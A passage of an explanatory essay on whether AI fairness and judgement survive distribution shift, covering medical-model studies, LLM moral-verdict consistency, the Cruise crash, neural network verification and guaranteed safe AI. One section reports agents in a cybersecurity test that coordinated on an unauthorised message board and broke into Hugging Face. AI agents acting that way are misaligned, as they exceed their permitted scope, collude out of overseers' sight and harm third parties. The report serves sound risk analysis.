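Outcomes from the target distribution remove the problem. If the lender learns the outcomes for a random sample of 1,000 new applicants and finds an error rate of 10%, a 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%, whatever the old loans were like. The sample contains immigrants in proportion to their numbers, so the two worlds no longer produce the same data. The old loans may then become a hindrance. In an analysis that Redko and colleagues report, it is best to ignore them once the number of labelled target cases reaches $V/a^2$, where $a$ is the total discrepancy between the populations, including $\lambda$. With $V = 11$ and $a = 0.1$, the threshold is 1,100 cases.

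The lender can check that it drew the sample at random, but to get the outcomes it has to lend to people it would otherwise refuse, some of whom will end up with debts they cannot pay, and then wait perhaps two years. By then, the applicant pool may have changed again.

Known physical limits can help even when no outcomes have been observed. If the motor of a care robot's arm is too weak to injure anyone, the arm cannot crush a hand. An engineer can measure the motor's force, and the limit holds in any room, however unfamiliar, as long as nobody replaces the motor. Limits on what a sensor can register may also justify assuming that inputs lie within a region of known size, but they don't usually justify assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

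Lending has few limits of this kind, but a lender can set some. If it lends an unfamiliar applicant at most \$500 for a year at 40% interest, with no further fees, the applicant never owes more than \$700. This limits the harm from a wrong approval in either world, but not the harm to someone who needed a larger loan and would have repaid it.

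## Whether fairness and good judgement have carried over in practice

The theorems prove that a model that is fair in one population can be unfair in another, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers need cases from both populations and the outcome of each. Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, but hospitals usually learn a patient's diagnosis whatever a model predicted. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine.

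### Skin conditions and intensive care

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, moved two models from one clinical setting to another. The first model classifies photographs of a patient's skin into 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. They trained it on 12,024 cases from two American states and counted a prediction as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points in the American test cases, but by up to 12.86 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia.

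Several things had changed at once, which Schrouff and colleagues call a compound shift. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Some conditions were more common in one country's patients than in the other's, even among patients of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, eczema made up more of the American cases, and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun exposure, made up more of the Colombian ones. The photographs also differed between the two countries, even for patients with the same age, sex and condition.

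It matters what has changed between settings, because most remedies assume that only one thing has. The gap in demographic parity stays the same if each group's files have the same distribution in both settings. The gap in equalised odds stays the same if, within each group, the files of people with the same outcome have the same distribution in both settings. The second condition held when the large employer in group B closed, so the hypothetical lender still satisfied equalised odds afterwards. Neither condition held for the skin model.

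The second model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units of a Boston hospital and applied it to 10,442 patients in the hospital's cardiac units. The difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 1 to 2.7 points, but the increase may be due to chance. The test set from the general units had about 1,760 patients, half of them men, so if the model is right about 75% of the time, the 1-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

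The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but the model did comparatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and comparatively well for them in the cardiac units. A certificate that the gap is at most 8 points could have been true in both kinds of unit, although the errors affected different age groups.

The researchers then adjusted the predictions so that equalised odds held almost exactly across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the gap rose to 11.4 points and the violation of equalised odds roughly tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16. Another remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the conditions for fairness to carry over. No inputs would have qualified here, because the reason for a patient's admission, which the model does not receive,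 influences nearly everything else in the record.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how regularly fairness carries over by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Each model was trained either to detect one of three conditions or to recognise that an image shows no disease. Some of the training methods were standard and others were meant to make the models fairer. The fairness methods worked on the Boston X-rays. For example, standard models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients under 40, and some of the fairness methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

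The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better overall in Boston generally also did so elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. For each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, such as age or race, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three were positive but weak. In the other eight cases, a model's fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to its fairness elsewhere.

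A correlation only compares models with one another, so it can equal 1 even if every model's gap doubles at the new site. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the gap grew for a model trained at Stanford to recognise images without disease. A false positive here means that the model labels a sick patient healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. It had risen for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

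One likely cause is that these networks detect a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray and can use them as shortcuts. If older patients in the training data are usually sick, a network can treat signs of age as signs of disease, which may mislead it at a hospital with healthier older patients. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the least recoverable information about these characteristics gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This is useful to developers, but an average over 42 settings does not limit the gap at any particular hospital.

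*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication. It compared groups of patients within hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. At neither hospital was any model significantly better for one race than for another at giving higher scores to images with a condition than to images without it. However, when all patients shared the same cut-off, false positive rates often differed significantly between races. At one hospital they differed in 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images in the worse-off group. At the other they differed in 54 models, with a median of 6.

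So the models ranked patients within each race about equally well, but gave one group higher scores overall. A certificate of equal ranking accuracy might therefore have held at both hospitals, unlike a certificate of equal error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, examining each group's cut-off before retraining a model. This resembles the remedy Hardt and colleagues proposed for credit scores. The differences were larger at one hospital, so cut-offs that suit one may not suit the other.

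### Changes of place and changes over time

Credit decisions have more in common with predictions of income than with radiology. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used surveys by the US Census Bureau to predict whether a person with a job earns more than \$50,000 a year. Their model, a combination of many small decision trees, uses ten facts about each person, including age, race and sex. (Chen and colleagues also used census data to test their bounds.)

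When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on the 49 others, its accuracy and the demographic parity gap between racial groups could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy parity in its own state could violate it in another. Time made less difference. When they trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the parity gap hardly changed, whether or not they had adjusted the model for parity.

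A stable gap can still be large. In the national data, the unadjusted model predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for black people. An adjustment reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than between states. One possible reason is that the American economy grew throughout those years, so the test included nothing like the mortgage crisis.

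Over a longer period, fairness did drift. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations at American hospitals for military veterans. They trained three models on the 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between black and white patients, and between women and men, changed over time on several measures.

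Davis and colleagues also updated copies of the models whenever predicted and actual frequencies had diverged across all patients. The readmission model needed six updates, the pneumonia model four and the mortality model two. The updates affected overall performance more than fairness. Some restored a fairness gap to its earlier size, while others widened it, even when it had been stable. This is to be expected, since an update that corrects the average mostly corrects errors about the majority, and men accounted for 91% of the operations. The small number of women also makes the results for them less certain. In 2013, the pneumonia model's detection rate was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 34 points.

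*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model for predicting prolonged opioid use that researchers applied to the veterans' health system, where such use is more common. The model performed worse there, especially for patients with depression or previous exposure to opioids, whose risk it underestimated. The differences between groups persisted after researchers retrained the model on local data.

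### Unpublished results and ambiguous gaps

None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many models have moved to a new setting without trouble. A hospital that finds no change in fairness has little reason to write a paper. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt a model from elsewhere and fairness gets worse at 10 of them. If all 10 publish their results but only 5 of the other 90 do, two thirds of the published studies will report a failure, although the true rate is 10%. Selective publication can also hide failures, since a company whose product treats some patients worse may prefer not to disclose it. Yang and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because it reports on all 16 combinations, including those where fairness carried over.

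Many researchers never check whether fairness and good judgement carry over. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that read ultrasound images of unborn babies. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared results across groups of mothers. Five of these found significant gaps of more than 5 points, but that share may overstate how common such gaps are, because researchers may be more likely to look where they suspect a problem.

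When a gap does appear, its cause may be unclear. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) points out that people often read a drop in performance at a new hospital as a flaw in the model. In a comparison of several hospitals, the results changed when the researchers looked only at new patients who resembled those from the original hospitals. If the model still does well for these patients, the drop comes from a different mix of patients. The cause makes no difference to a misdiagnosed patient, but it affects how the hospital should respond. The answers labelled correct in the data may also differ between sites. If doctors in Colombia and the United States give different names to the same rash, some of the skin model's apparent errors are disagreements between doctors.

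These studies also compare predictions with records, so they don't show what would have happened to patients if doctors had acted on the predictions. Yang and colleagues note that even a fair model may not lead to fair outcomes.

### Moral verdicts

Moral judgements usually cannot be checked against a later outcome, so researchers often test whether a model gives the same verdict when they change something that should not matter. This consistency is a weak requirement, because a model that condemns everything meets it.

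*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an early attempt at a general moral judge. Its developers trained a language model on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations and let the public try it online. Users soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could change its verdict. Critics also objected that such a model only predicts what people would say about an action.

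The problem persists in later, much more capable language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 verdicts from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on personal conflicts of the kind that people submit to a Reddit forum to ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, superficial changes to the text left the verdict the same, but a change in the point of view reversed it. If a lender used such a model to handle requests for more time to repay, the decision could depend on whether the model received the borrower's own letter or a clerk's summary.

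Some of these reversals may be defensible, because a first-person narrator may have left out unflattering details, and a sensible reader would take that into account. The reversals were also concentrated in ambiguous cases, where people disagree too. But van Nuenen is right to worry that verdicts could come to depend on how skilfully people present their case.

Passing one consistency test is not good evidence of passing another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on moral arguments it had graded itself. They then measured how often its verdict flipped when they swapped the order of the two options. They also presented each conflict from both sides and counted how often the model agreed with the narrator both times. The table includes two variants that had example answers in the prompt instead of extra training.

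| | Verdict flips when the options change places | Model sides with the narrator both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| After training | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| With four carefully chosen examples | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| With arbitrary examples | 4.3% | 48.8% |

Training more than halved the first problem but barely changed the second. Even arbitrary examples made the model less sensitive to the order of the options, so this kind of stability seems easy to produce and need not reflect better judgement. The carefully chosen examples reduced the bias towards the narrator, but the model still sided with both parties in about a quarter of the conflicts.

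*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least 9 out of 10 reworded cases. But with only 10 pairs, each rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points. The paper also tested 10 cases in three versions that differed only in the demographic details of the people involved. The number of cases with inconsistent verdicts fell from 3 to 1 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2 to 1 for GPT-5.5 when the models used extended reasoning. The test doesn't show which group got the harsher verdicts.

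*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The advice shifted users' own judgements, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

All these tests present familiar kinds of dilemma in different ways, so they provide little evidence about situations unlike any in the training data, such as a conflict over a technology that does not exist yet. Such situations are hard to test, partly because people may not agree on the right verdict.

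### A rare event on the road

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her along the road when it moved again. She survived with severe injuries. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, a safety function caused the dragging. After the collision, the taxi tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over, but it had not detected the woman underneath.

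Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that blocks traffic can cause another accident, but with a person under the car it was the worst available choice. The failure was partly one of perception. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, and did not recognise her later even though a camera showed part of her legs. But the rule was also at fault, because it let the car move without this important information. A more cautious rule would have made the car wait for a person to confirm remotely that it was safe to move. To follow that rule, the software only needed to detect that a crash had happened, not identify what kind.

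One accident does not show how often such situations occur, and tests can easily miss them. If something happens on average once in 10 million miles, a company must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Evidence from the road also depends on what operators disclose, and Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to regulators.

### Agents that left the limits of a test

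AI agents can fail in ways that no list of questions covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At least one agent called the activity malicious in its reasoning and stayed out of it, so the relevant facts were not hidden from every agent.

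The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that, apart from the exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The incident does not show how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary work, or whether they would have behaved better outside a test. But the number of agents involved matters when estimating risk from separate trials. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so. Once agents can communicate, one agent's behaviour can change the situation the others face, so a low failure rate among isolated agents does not establish a low rate for the group.

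## Mathematical proofs about trained models

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof that a particular neural network follows a rule on every possible input, and such a proof would hold under any distribution shift. Programs called verifiers search for proofs about networks that cover either all possible inputs or a limited region of them.

### Bounding the output of a network

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

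To verify a network, someone specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in it. Verification software then calculates limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If every output within these limits meets the condition, the calculation is a proof. Otherwise the condition may be false, or the limits may be too loose, so the software splits the region and tries again on each part. It also searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the condition.

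Consider a credit model with only two units,

$$s(x,a) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1 + 0.2a) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $x$ is the applicant's income, scaled so that all past applicants lie between 0 and 1, and $a$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The lender wants to know how much changing $a$ from 0 to 1 can affect anyone's score. The verifier therefore compares two copies of the network that receive the same $x$, one with $a = 1$ and one with $a = 0$.

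The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1 if $a = 0$, and between 0 and 1.2 if $a = 1$. The second unit outputs the same number in both copies, so it cancels. The effect of changing $a$ therefore lies between $0 - 1 = -1$ and $1.2 - 0 = 1.2$. A verifier that does not account for the cancellation would get an even wider range, from −1.5 to 1.7. These limits are correct but too wide to be useful, because interval arithmetic does not require both copies to have the same $x$. An effect of 1.2 would need $x = 1$ in one copy and $x \le 0.5$ in the other.

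A better method uses straight lines as limits. Between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(2x - 0.8)$ is never above $1.2x$, and $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is never below $0.6(2x - 1)$. The effect is therefore at most

$$1.2x - 0.6(2x - 1) = 0.6.$$

A similar calculation gives a lower limit of −0.4. Any slope from 0 to 1 would have been valid, but 0.6 gives the tightest result. The best current verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

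Branch and bound is the method of splitting the region until the limits are tight enough. For $x$ up to 0.5, intervals already put the effect between 0 and 0.2. If the verifier cuts the other half into 20 equal pieces, they put it between 0.15 and 0.25 on each piece. But with ten inputs instead of one, cutting each into 20 pieces would produce about $10^{13}$ boxes. Verifiers therefore often split on the units instead. A ReLU unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and in each case the calculation is linear. In the example this leaves three cases:

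- If $x \ge 0.5$, the first unit passes on its sum in both copies, and the effect is exactly 0.2.
- If $0.4 \le x < 0.5$, it does so only in the copy with $a = 1$, and the effect is $2x - 0.8$, which is between 0 and 0.2.
- If $x < 0.4$, it outputs zero in both copies, and there is no effect.

The effect is therefore between 0 and 0.2 for every $x$, inside or outside the range of past applicants. This also follows directly, since adding 0.2 to a number raises its ReLU by at least 0 and at most 0.2.

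An exact solver gives all the cases to a general optimisation program at once. Suppose a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Its output $y$ equals $\text{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when some $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\delta, \quad y \le z - l(1 - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$ these conditions force $y = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $y = 0$. The optimiser then searches for the largest and smallest effect that all the conditions allow. Given enough time, it finds the exact answer, but a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases.

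| Method | Limits on the effect of $a$ | Values of $x$ covered |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1.2 | 0 to 1 |
| Straight lines | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals after splitting $x$ into 21 pieces | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Splitting on the units | 0 to 0.2 | All |

### What the lender can conclude

If everyone who applies next year has an income of $x = 3$, the effect of group on the score is still at most 0.2. The proof by 21 pieces is weaker in this respect, because it doesn't cover an applicant with $x = 1.3$. A lender that relies on it has to extend the region it covers or send such applications to a person.

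The proof limits how much group can change the score, but a change within that limit can still change the decision. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.3. An applicant with $x = 0.7$ scores 0.45 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so a verifier used to check that group never changes a decision would return this applicant as a counterexample. Group also changes the decision for everyone else with $x$ from 0.64 up to 0.72. These people could rise from 1% of applicants before a shift to 20% after it, and the proof about scores would still hold.

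The lender could remove $a$ from the model so that the group entry has no effect. But $x$ can still act as a proxy for group. If the lender estimates income from postcodes, and these give $x = 0.8$ for group A and $x = 0.6$ for group B, the model without $a$ scores A at 0.5 and B at 0. It therefore approves everybody in A and nobody in B. The proof also doesn't establish that the score is right, because that depends on who repays.

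### The cost of verification

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann notes. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when one exists.

Verifying a network is difficult because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ must each be true (1) or false (0), and one clause of the puzzle is "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$". The unit $\text{ReLU}(1 - p - (1 - q) - r)$ outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For $p$ from 0 to 1, the expression $p - \text{ReLU}(2p - 1)$ is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between. A verifier that can tell whether some input makes all such outputs zero can solve any puzzle of this kind.

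This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how verifiers perform on particular networks. Four verifiers solved every problem in a set of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. A second set uses networks from a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property could take days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems in the set, each within a limit of about two minutes.

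The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

| Task of the network | Adjustable numbers | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
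| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising objects (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

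A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of it. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled every problem about a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover, and some problems for the 138-million-parameter network allow only one pixel of a photograph to change.

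The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who submit problems choose how hard they are. The submitters of the CIFAR-100 set, for example, removed cases that a basic method could prove. The sets also change from year to year, so one cannot read progress from the percentages. (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets, compared with 30 in 2026.)

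A less selective test used 60,000 problems about six image networks that developers had trained specifically to be robust and verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for the worst network. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the answer was correct and stayed the same under tiny changes to the pixels. A network trained for changes four times as large classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable under those changes for 35.5%.

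A credit model with a few dozen inputs is closer in size to the sentence classifiers than to the image networks, which is encouraging for lenders. However, the sentence problems cover only small boxes around known sentences, and a lender needs a proof that covers every applicant.

### Mistakes by verifiers

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Of the 13 verifiers in the competition, eight gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did this once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. One unfinished tool did it 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

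The organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a claimed proof if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, but if nobody finds one, a false proof counts as correct. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but these problems would be unlikely to reveal a mistake, because the people who submitted them had removed most cases with counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round every intermediate result.

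A good safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof in a form that a small separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. With this safeguard, it would also matter less who wrote the verifier. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded mistake, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A bank could not easily review such a program line by line, but it could run a simple checker on any proof the program wrote out.

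### Fairness for every possible applicant

Most of the competition's image problems concern small changes to one given image. Fairness between individuals, as *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) points out, instead requires similar results for any two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, whatever the rest of their files contain. Proofs about inputs near particular files are not enough, however many files are checked. The paper encodes two copies of the network for an exact solver and gives both the same unprotected inputs, as in the two-unit example. If the characteristic has more than two values, comparing every pair of them is sufficient.

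Doubling the network squares the number of combinations to consider, from $2^n$ to $2^{2n}$, although many of these may be impossible. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which follows a pair of nearly identical applicants through the two copies, records which units pass on their sums, and then solves for a pair that takes a different path. If PyFair checks every path without finding an unfair pair, it proves that none exists. In the paper's experiments, PyFair was good at finding unfair pairs, but the number of paths was the main obstacle to proving that none exist.

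The competition's standard format for stating properties could not express a comparison between two copies until a new version added this in 2026. None of the problems that year concerned fairness between groups of people, so the 94% provides little evidence about how often such proofs succeed.

A proof for every input also covers impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so a model may fail verification because of how it treats someone who will never apply. The lender can exclude such applicants from the region the proof covers, but only if they are impossible, not just absent from past applications. For example, even if no past applicant under 25 owned a house outright, one might next year.

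When the verifier finds a real unfair pair, the lender still has an unfair model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes this point and proposes building fairness into training instead.

### Proofs that cover a described shift

Some verification problems include a model of how the inputs may change. In one set from the competition, a network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit feeds into a network that reads digits. The verifier has to prove that the second network correctly reads every version up to a certain slant. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Such a proof covers each generated image, unlike a guarantee about averages over a set of distributions.

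But the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it doesn't apply to people who slant their digits in some other way. Another set of problems concerns a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, with a generating network replacing the camera. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems, but their proofs don't cover real photographs that the generating network would not produce, such as one of a snow-covered taxiway.

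### Robots with verified ethical rules

Researchers on machine ethics have mostly avoided these difficulties by keeping the ethical rules out of the network. A separate program applies the rules to actions that other parts of the robot propose, and this program is short and explicit enough to verify. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws: a robot must protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. They chose these laws as a familiar example and don't consider them a workable code of ethics.

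In tests, the program ran on a small humanoid robot while a second robot played the human. The first robot simulated the outcome of each available task to estimate how close to danger the human would end up, how far the robot would be from where the human had sent it, and how close to danger the robot would be. The program compared tasks by the first measure, and moved to the second and then the third only if it found no significant difference. In one trial the "human" walked towards a dangerous object after ordering the robot to go there too. The robot ignored the order and stepped in the way, then obeyed once the "human" had stopped.

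To verify the program, Bremner and colleagues used model checking, which explores every state that a program can reach. They stated the laws in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually", and added an operator $B$ for what the robot believes. In outline, the first law for two tasks is

$$\Box\big(B(\text{task 1 is the plan}) \rightarrow \neg(\text{task 2 is significantly safer for the human})\big).$$

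With two tasks, the checker explored 1,192 states and proved each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, it had not finished after a week. The researchers then added the assumption that comparisons are consistent: if task A is safer than B, and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. This reduced the number of states to 1.7 million, and each proof took about three days. The guarantee that the robot always chooses a task also depends on this assumption, because without it the comparisons could be circular and the robot would choose nothing.

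Writing the laws as formulas can introduce errors. In the published paper, no single reading of the comparison symbol makes all three formulas match the sentences that explain them. This may be only a typo in the paper, but a proof of the wrong formula would have looked just as convincing.

The checker tries every combination of inputs to the program, so the result holds however the robot's surroundings change, as with the proof about the two-unit credit model. The result also has the same weakness, because the program receives its information from the rest of the robot, and the proof does not establish that this information is accurate. In the experiments, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots, and the researchers had told the robot which object was dangerous. If the cameras had placed a person two metres from her true position, the robot could have walked away from her while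 following all the verified rules. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this. They hold that one can show that such a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. Similarly, a proof that the Cruise taxi followed its rule for pulling over would not have helped the pedestrian underneath it.

In their 2018 survey *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik observe that most work on machine ethics relies on a similar assumption, usually unstated, that complex and nuanced information is available to the program. ETHAN, a system that chooses between emergency plans using a ranked list of principles, also relies on this assumption. To verify ETHAN, researchers replaced the planner with a component that attached violations to plans at random. They proved that ETHAN picks a plan only if every alternative carries a more serious violation.

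Researchers have also tried to include the surroundings. For an earlier robot, they modelled the room as a 5-by-5 grid, added probabilities for how a person moves, and calculated the chance that the robot would reach the person in time. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the calculated probabilities differed greatly from those in experiments, largely because the grid was too unlike the real room. The room contained two robots and a few objects, so it was far simpler than a street or a credit market.

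### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues put forward in 2024. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The result would be a quantitative guarantee, for example that the probability of a certain harm is below one in a million.

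Engineers can already do this for small control systems. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The world model is a small network that approximates the drone's motion in two dimensions, and the specification requires the drone to be stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

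Großmann accepts that the proposal offers a different route to safety, but doubts that anyone can model the world accurately enough, especially where it is open and changing. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $p$ in the world model, and that the model's probability for any event is within $\delta$ of the true one. Then

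$$P(\text{harm in the real world}) \le p + \delta.$$

If $p$ is one in a million but $\delta$ is 1%, the real guarantee is only about 1%, and a better proof cannot improve it. Großmann also argues that AI systems change the societies they operate in, through feedback loops and thresholds that are hard to predict. For instance, a lender might verify its model against a simulated economy in which other lenders behave as before. If the lenders all use similar models and cut lending at the same sign of trouble, they may cause a recession that the simulation left out.

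One reply is that a world model can allow many possibilities instead of predicting a single outcome, and the guarantee then holds as long as reality is one of them. Bremner and colleagues did this when they let their robot's inputs take any combination of values. However, the more possibilities a model allows, the less one can prove, and they could not prove that the robot would always choose a task until they restricted the inputs. A lender would face the same trade-off. If its world model allows any number of borrowers to lose their jobs, the lender cannot prove that at most 10% will default. If the model assumes that at most 8% of borrowers lose their jobs, such a proof may be possible, but it will not apply in a recession where 12% do.

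A second reply is to choose systems for which a few reliable facts are enough, such as the maximum force of a robot arm's motor. This works well for physical limits and for rules about the system's own actions, such as a cap on loan size. It helps much less when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the system is meant to do many tasks in many settings.

Defenders can also point out that any judgement that a system is safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people examine those beliefs. This is an advantage over an engineer's unstated confidence and a reason to write assumptions down, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

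Even with an accurate world model, the number of decisions matters because, as Großmann stresses, rare failures accumulate. If a system makes a billion decisions, a proven failure rate of one in a million still allows an average of 1,000 failures, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

In 2026 the three components are at very different stages. Verifiers have improved enough to settle most of the competition's problems, and its control systems come with specifications that engineers agree on. But the world models in these problems are small. Apart from the quadrotor, one set of problems includes control systems described by two to six numbers, such as position and speed. A world model for a lender would have to cover borrowers, employers, landlords and rival lenders, and the people writing its specification would have to choose which of the competing definitions of fairness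 the lender must satisfy.

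## Fairness guarantees for shifts of limited size

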